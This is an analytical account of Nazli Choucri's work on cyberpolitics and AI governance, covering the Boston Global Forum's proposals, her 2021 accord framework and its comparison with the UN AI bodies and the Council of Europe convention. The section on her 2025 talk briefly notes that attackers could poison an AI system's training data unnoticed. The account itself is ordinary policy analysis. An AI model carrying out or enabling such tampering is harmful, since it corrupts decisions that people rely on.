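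SoS-VO's *Policy Analytics for Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the project's page on a website for security researchers, describes the procedure. The team started with NIST's written model of the grid, identified which parts needed information from which others, and entered these links in a dependency structure matrix. They rebuilt the matrix to check it, corrected it, and rearranged it to group closely connected parts. Then they added the policy documents, linking security requirements to the objectives they served and the parts of the grid they covered. An analyst could use the expanded matrix to trace how a weakness in one component might affect others, or to examine what would happen if a component failed.

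According to SoS-VO, the matrix revealed interconnections and "hidden features" of the grid. But most of the results SoS-VO lists are methods, tools and kinds of information, and it does not name any specific weakness that utilities had missed. It also does not report a comparison between analysts who used the matrix and analysts who only read the guidelines, which would be the obvious test of whether the work was worth the effort.

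The work took considerable effort. The team wrote rules for extracting data from the text and was still exploring ways to automate the whole process, so people presumably made many of the decisions about what a passage meant and which components it linked. In a separate project, Allen Moulton, Madnick and Choucri (2020) studied automatic and semi-automatic ways to extract knowledge from policy documents on military cyber operations. NSA staff asked whether the smart-grid methods could help build software that monitors compliance automatically. Such software would be useful, but any mistake in turning the rules into data would then lead to a mistake in enforcing them.

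Choucri has also taught two courses on the subject at MIT. "International Relations Theory in the Cyber Age" considers how existing theory can include cyberspace. "Cybersecurity" covers the sources of threats, the damage they do and how governments respond. She taught the second course first with Madnick and later with the computer scientist Alex Pentland. ECIR created nine courses in all, and 56 students, postdoctoral researchers and research collaborators took part in the project.

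### How well states have adapted

In the 2019 book, Choucri and Clark described cyberspace as "perhaps 'ultra-anarchic'". Scholars of international relations call the world anarchic because no authority stands above states, and the people in charge of cyberspace seemed to have bypassed states too. Banta called the book one of the more comprehensive and technologically sophisticated studies of its subject. He contrasted Choucri and Clark's view with work by Madeline Carr and others who think the internet is quite compatible with hierarchical power.

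Much of the evidence in his survey supports them. China moved from filtering foreign websites to paying pro-government commentators and punishing people who spread "rumours" online. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a US defence contractor, revealed how extensively the NSA was using the internet for surveillance at home and abroad. Some scholars had predicted that online commerce would force states to cooperate on cross-border taxation, but most governments extended their own tax laws instead. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, Lucie Kadlecová's *Cyber Sovereignty* shows that democracies have adapted too.

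Choucri did expect states to find this harder. In 2014 she told MIT News that online change was too fast for governments to control its effects on their own people. That claim now looks too strong, at least for China. But she never thought that states were helpless. In the same interview she asked whether the internet would stay open or become more compartmentalised, as it was in China. In an ECIR simulation of the Arab Spring, Daniel Goldsmith and Michael Siegel had already found that the internet helped both sides. Dissidents could spread messages faster, and regimes could block those messages and gather intelligence.

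Clark's layers help settle some of this disagreement. States have gained considerable control over users and information inside their own borders. They have had less success with the logical layer. Private bodies still run much of it, including the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which manages domain names. China and Russia have argued for years that governments should take over more of this layer. But as long as they want their citizens and companies to reach the rest of the world, they have a reason to keep using the same protocols as everyone else.

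## The Boston Global Forum and proposals for governing AI

Choucri has published most of her proposals for AI with the Boston Global Forum (BGF), a non-profit think tank founded in 2012. In 2015 the BGF set up the Michael Dukakis Institute to work mainly on cybersecurity and AI, according to the institute's own press release (Michael Dukakis Institute, 2018). Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts who ran for president in 1988, co-founded the BGF and chairs both organisations. Nguyen Anh Tuan, who founded the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet, is chief executive of the BGF and director of the institute. In November 2017 the institute launched the AI World Society (AIWS), an initiative to set norms for AI.

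Choucri is a founding member of AIWS. The Michael Dukakis Institute's undated profile *Prof. Nazli Choucri* gives her title there as cyber-politics director and lists her on the BGF's "Board of Thinkers". She was a BGF board member by September 2020, when she led a conference session described in AI World Society's *The History of AI event of 2020* (2020), and she was still on the board in November 2023.

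None of these organisations can make rules, so their standing depends on the people they bring together. Contributors to the Boston Global Forum's *Remaking the World* (2021) include Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Von der Leyen's chapter is her December 2020 speech accepting a BGF award, in which she proposed a transatlantic agreement on AI. She presented the proposal as a European plan, so the speech shows that the BGF could attract her attention, but not that it influenced her.

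The BGF's main partner at the UN is Academic Impact, a programme that more than 1,400 universities and other institutions have joined. Membership is free, and each year a member only has to show support for one of the programme's principles or one of the UN's development goals. Working with this programme does not mean that the UN's member states support the BGF. Another partner is the Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers.

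### Seven layers, a data centre and a social contract

Choucri's first AI paper with the group was the AIWS 7-Layer Model of April 2018, which she wrote with Dukakis, Nguyen, Allan Cytryn, Alex Jones, Thomas Patterson, Derek Reveron and David Silbersweig. They divided the work of making AI safe and useful into seven parts:

1. Principles that every AI system must follow.
2. Ethics, based on UN and UNESCO codes.
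3. Standards for developers and their data.
4. National and international laws.
5. Treaties and a global consensus.
6. Uses of AI in government.
7. Uses of AI in business.

The first five build on one another, as principles become standards, then laws, then treaties. The last two are areas where people would apply them.

The eight called each AI system an "AI Citizen". It must not threaten anyone's health, safety, dignity or freedom, or break the laws or norms of the society where it operates. These two rules conflict wherever the law restricts freedom. For example, a chatbot cannot follow both in a country that bans criticism of the government.

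They also asked G7 leaders to ban autonomous AI weapons, and planned to campaign for a peace treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. All seven layers were to be complete by February 2020, and later applications were to include an AIWS court and university. They admitted that the model was "aspirational and even idealistic".

Two months later, *The concept of AI-government* (Dukakis, Nguyen, Choucri and Patterson, 2018) proposed using AI in government, an idea that the Michael Dukakis Institute's press release calls Nguyen's "brainchild". The proposal centres on a National Decision Making and Data Center, which would collect and analyse huge amounts of data about public services and use it to evaluate programmes and officials. Humans would still make the decisions. "You're not going to have machines running the government," Dukakis said in the institute's *Governor Michael Dukakis*.

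The four also expected the centre to provide "an objective basis" for evaluation. This is more doubtful, because someone has to decide whether a benefits officer should score higher for speed or for accuracy, and more data will not settle that. A single national store of such data would also be an obvious target for hackers.

In December 2018, Choucri and nine others proposed an index to rate governments on AI ethics under four headings: transparency, regulation, promotion and implementation. They planned to rate the G7 countries and others such as Russia, China and India, and to raise their expectations as governments gained experience. Raising expectations over time is fair to governments that are just starting, but a country's score could fall without any change in its behaviour.

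The group's broadest proposal was a social contract, an agreement among members of society to cooperate, for a world with AI. Choucri and Dukakis issued the first version, *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in May with Nguyen, Patterson, Silbersweig, Alex Pentland of MIT, and Pham Trong Nghia, an official at Vietnam's National Assembly. The September version, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), has ten signatories. It omits Pham and adds former leaders of Latvia and Bosnia, the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols.

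The contract is supposed to balance power among governments, businesses, civil society, individuals and "AI assistants". Individuals would control their own data and could visit any website, while businesses would accept independent audits. The UN would adopt a convention on AI and create an agency for it. A Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance would handle enforcement. The May version listed eight suggested founding members (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan), but the September version listed none.

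Some of the provisions are hard to reconcile. Both versions call for a system to monitor individuals, governments and companies and evaluate how well they uphold the contract's norms. Governments would also reward citizens' good works with credits that citizens could exchange for money, products or services. Running such a system would probably require collecting the personal data that the contract lets people control. The contract also guarantees free expression online and bans disinformation, without settling who would decide what counts as disinformation.

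In the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri* (2020), Choucri compared the social contract to TCP/IP, the protocols that let computers on the internet communicate. She saw it as a similar platform for connecting governments, institutions and other interested parties. But a government can ignore the contract and carry on as before, whereas a computer that does not follow TCP/IP is cut off from the others. The closest equivalent to being cut off is a plan to encourage companies to trade only with countries and firms that uphold the contract. That could work if most of the world's large economies took part, but the contract does not explain why they would.

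### The draft framework of 2021

Dukakis announced an initiative for an Artificial Intelligence International Accord (AIIA) in January 2021. Choucri wrote the draft framework, which appeared that year as a chapter of *Remaking the World*. She reissued it as an MIT working paper, *Framework for Global Accord on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), with support from her department and the US Defense Department.

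She organised the case for an accord around four questions, including what it should be, why it was needed and who should take part. She argued that it should be an inclusive and equitable agreement about relationships among people, governments and other important entities. It would state common concerns and find fair ways of managing threats. Citizens, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators and specialists in ethics should all take part, since each has power of its own.

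Her answer to the fourth question, how to do it, was a set of principles:

1. Fairness and justice for all.
2. Responsibility and accountability for decisions, both public and private.
3. The precautionary principle for innovations and applications.
4. Ethics in AI, based on whatever different cultures' ethical systems have in common.

Both the original chapter and the later selection that Choucri published online as *Framework for AI Global Accord* refer to five principles but list only these four, so "five" is probably a mistake.

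The draft would begin with a preamble committing its signatories to human rights, precaution and a worldwide programme of AI education. Choucri thought that unrestricted use of AI was unacceptable to the international community and that a total ban was perhaps unreasonable for now. She therefore proposed duties for each group, which the table summarizes.

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Avoid causing digital damage; do not use malware or spread misinformation |
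| Governments | Carry out internationally agreed AI policies; educate citizens; encourage responsible use |
| States acting together | Protect human rights; combat misinformation; form a worldwide alliance for digital governance |
| UN and other international organisations | Collect data; lay legal foundations; help design judicial systems for AI |
| Businesses | Allow independent audits; adopt common standards, with penalties for non-compliance |
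| Civil society | Monitor governments and firms; support data cooperatives, in which people pool personal data for the group's benefit |

Individuals would also have rights concerning data and the internet, a right to education about AI, and a say in AI policy. Some of the UN's duties are less suited to a treaty, because governments are unlikely to negotiate over a think tank's own projects. These duties include contributing to a "Global Enlightenment Prize" and supporting AIWS City, a virtual city that the BGF planned for testing its ideas.

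Choucri named two existing laws as models. The Convention on Cybercrime requires countries to outlaw acts such as hacking and to help with one another's investigations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data and lets regulators fine companies that violate them. She valued both as specific policies that protect the integrity of information.

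To support the accord, she also proposed a code of ethics for developers and users, systems to monitor how governments, companies and individuals use AI, and certification for AI assistants. A multidisciplinary scientific committee would review innovations and issue directives for their safe use. The Social Contract would support all these measures, and a World Alliance for Digital Governance would enforce the accord as "the global authority".

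### Consensus, enforcement and precaution

The framework relies on consensus, which Choucri contrasted with force and with formal regulation or legislation. Yet both of her models are binding law, and she wanted a global authority to enforce the accord. These ideas are partly compatible, because states often agree by consensus to rules that then bind them. But she assigned implementation to national authorities and did not say who would belong to the alliance, how it would reach decisions or what it could do to a government that broke the rules.

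Her closing remarks make this harder to resolve, because she wrote that punishments "do not work". She also asked "Whom to punish?", since many large technology firms are bigger than most countries. The question is a good one, but under the framework businesses are already meant to face penalties and support a system of sanctions.

Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, gave a clearer answer at a BGF event on the accord. He wanted binding rules because AI gives states power over individuals and gives corporations power over both. His model was the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers a largely unexplored domain and has its own court. Negotiating that convention took nine years, it took another twelve to enter into force, and the United States has never joined. That timetable should have worried Choucri, who had written for years that technology changes much faster than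 institutions do and repeated the point in the framework.

Another problem is that Choucri's version of the precautionary principle is much weaker than the best-known one. That version, from the 1992 Earth Summit on which she had advised, is that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Choucri called the principle well established, but wrote that it "does not push for regulation" and supports exploring the unknown with care. If a company wanted to release a system whose dangers nobody understood, the Earth Summit's version would give a government a reason to step in, whereas under Choucri's the company should be careful and would apparently decide for itself what that means. For her scientific committee to decide instead, companies would have to follow its directives, which would be regulation.

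### The framework and the institutions of 2026

Some international institutions now resemble parts of the framework. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles Choucri's scientific committee, but it summarises evidence and may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue brings together governments and other interested groups for discussion, much as she wanted, but has no enforcement power. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026.

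The closest thing to the accord is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists twenty-one signatories, including the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. The database lists only the European Union as having ratified the convention, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so all three are still needed.

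The signatories largely resemble the alliance that Choucri and her colleagues sketched in May 2020. Six of the eight founding members they proposed have signed, counting Germany and France through the EU, but India and Australia have not. China and Russia have not signed either, so the convention is far from the worldwide agreement she had in mind in 2021.

The convention also treats companies differently. Choucri gave businesses duties of their own, whereas the convention binds governments and leaves them some choice about how to deal with private firms. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's obligations to firms through its AI Act, and Norway will also apply the obligations to firms. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". This flexibility probably makes the convention easier to sign but weakens the common rules for the firms that build most AI systems.

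These similarities do not show that the BGF influenced anyone. Many people were proposing scientific panels and AI treaties in the same years, and no evidence connects the UN bodies or the convention to Choucri's draft. The clearest borrowing is in the BGF's own *An AI Bill of Rights Must be Global*, where Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland repeated some of her principles almost word for word.

### Counting ethics policies

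Choucri's proposals for the BGF are statements about AI ethics, but by the end of 2022 she was more interested in whether anyone followed such principles. In *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Choucri (2022) complained that there were many such statements but few ethical practices, and that organisations rarely, if ever, applied ethics codes in their work.

In a companion text, *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Toward Systemic Empirical Analysis*, Choucri described research that could test the complaint. She and her team had already recorded the main features of many ethics statements and formal national AI policies. They planned to review existing work, build a database that separates aspirations from policies in operation, and look for common features and outliers. They would then build a searchable classification of the subject and compare each country's AI policies with its other characteristics.

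That last comparison is the most promising part of the plan. The team had not yet examined whether a country's AI policy is related to its AI capability. If the strictest policies came from countries with little AI to regulate, a count of policies would be a misleading measure of progress. The team would still need evidence of what companies and agencies do, because even a detailed policy may have no effect.

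At a Boston Global Forum conference in November 2023, Choucri said that about 74 countries had formal AI policies, citing the policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In the forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri* (2023), she wondered whether the outliers among them were outrageous and others should ignore them, or whether an international approach should include them.

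### The 2025 Harvard talk

Choucri spoke at another BGF conference at Harvard on 4 November 2025. The Boston Global Forum's *Governance, Security, and Alignment* (2025) mostly paraphrases her talk, with two short quotations.

According to this summary, she began by distinguishing the use of AI in government from the government of AI. The first was advancing quickly and often working well. The second was much harder, because people agree that AI needs guardrails but disagree about what they should be and who should set them. The 2018 paper on AI-Government was about the first problem, and most of her later work is about the second.

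She thought cybersecurity was the neglected part of both. AI can help defend computer networks, but people understand much less about how attacks on networks could compromise AI. An attacker might, for example, tamper with a system's training data, and its owners might not notice until it started making bad decisions. This risk is a serious objection to a national decision-making centre like the one she had helped propose seven years earlier.

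Choucri also said that recent MIT research on digital harms had surprised her. The BGF paraphrased her as saying that human malice was real but not the main cause of harm, and that large-scale harms increasingly came from automated processes that amplify risks. The BGF's summary does not name the research. It may have been the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks described in other publications and found that more of them were attributed to AI systems than to people. If so, the finding is about the risks researchers describe, and the harms people have actually suffered could have a different pattern of causes.

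She then discussed alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. She reportedly considered ethics important but insufficient, and said that if developers achieved alignment, "a major dilemma would be lifted". That seems right, but alignment would leave open whose intentions the system should follow. A perfectly aligned system would work as well for a government that wanted to spy on its citizens as for one that wanted to treat their illnesses.

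Choucri ended by calling AI geopolitics "one of the greatest dilemmas now", but did not elaborate. In 2021 she had urged governments to negotiate while the lines of political contention were "not yet clearly drawn". Her 2025 remark suggests she thought this opportunity was passing.

The BGF has since moved towards a more American approach. At its May 2026 conference, participants adopted a "Boston Declaration on America at 250", and the central theme was an AI order that America would design and other countries would choose to join. The Boston Global Forum's *America at 250* (2026) names Dukakis and Nguyen, whose new book provided the ideas for the event, but does not mention Choucri, so it is not evidence of her views.
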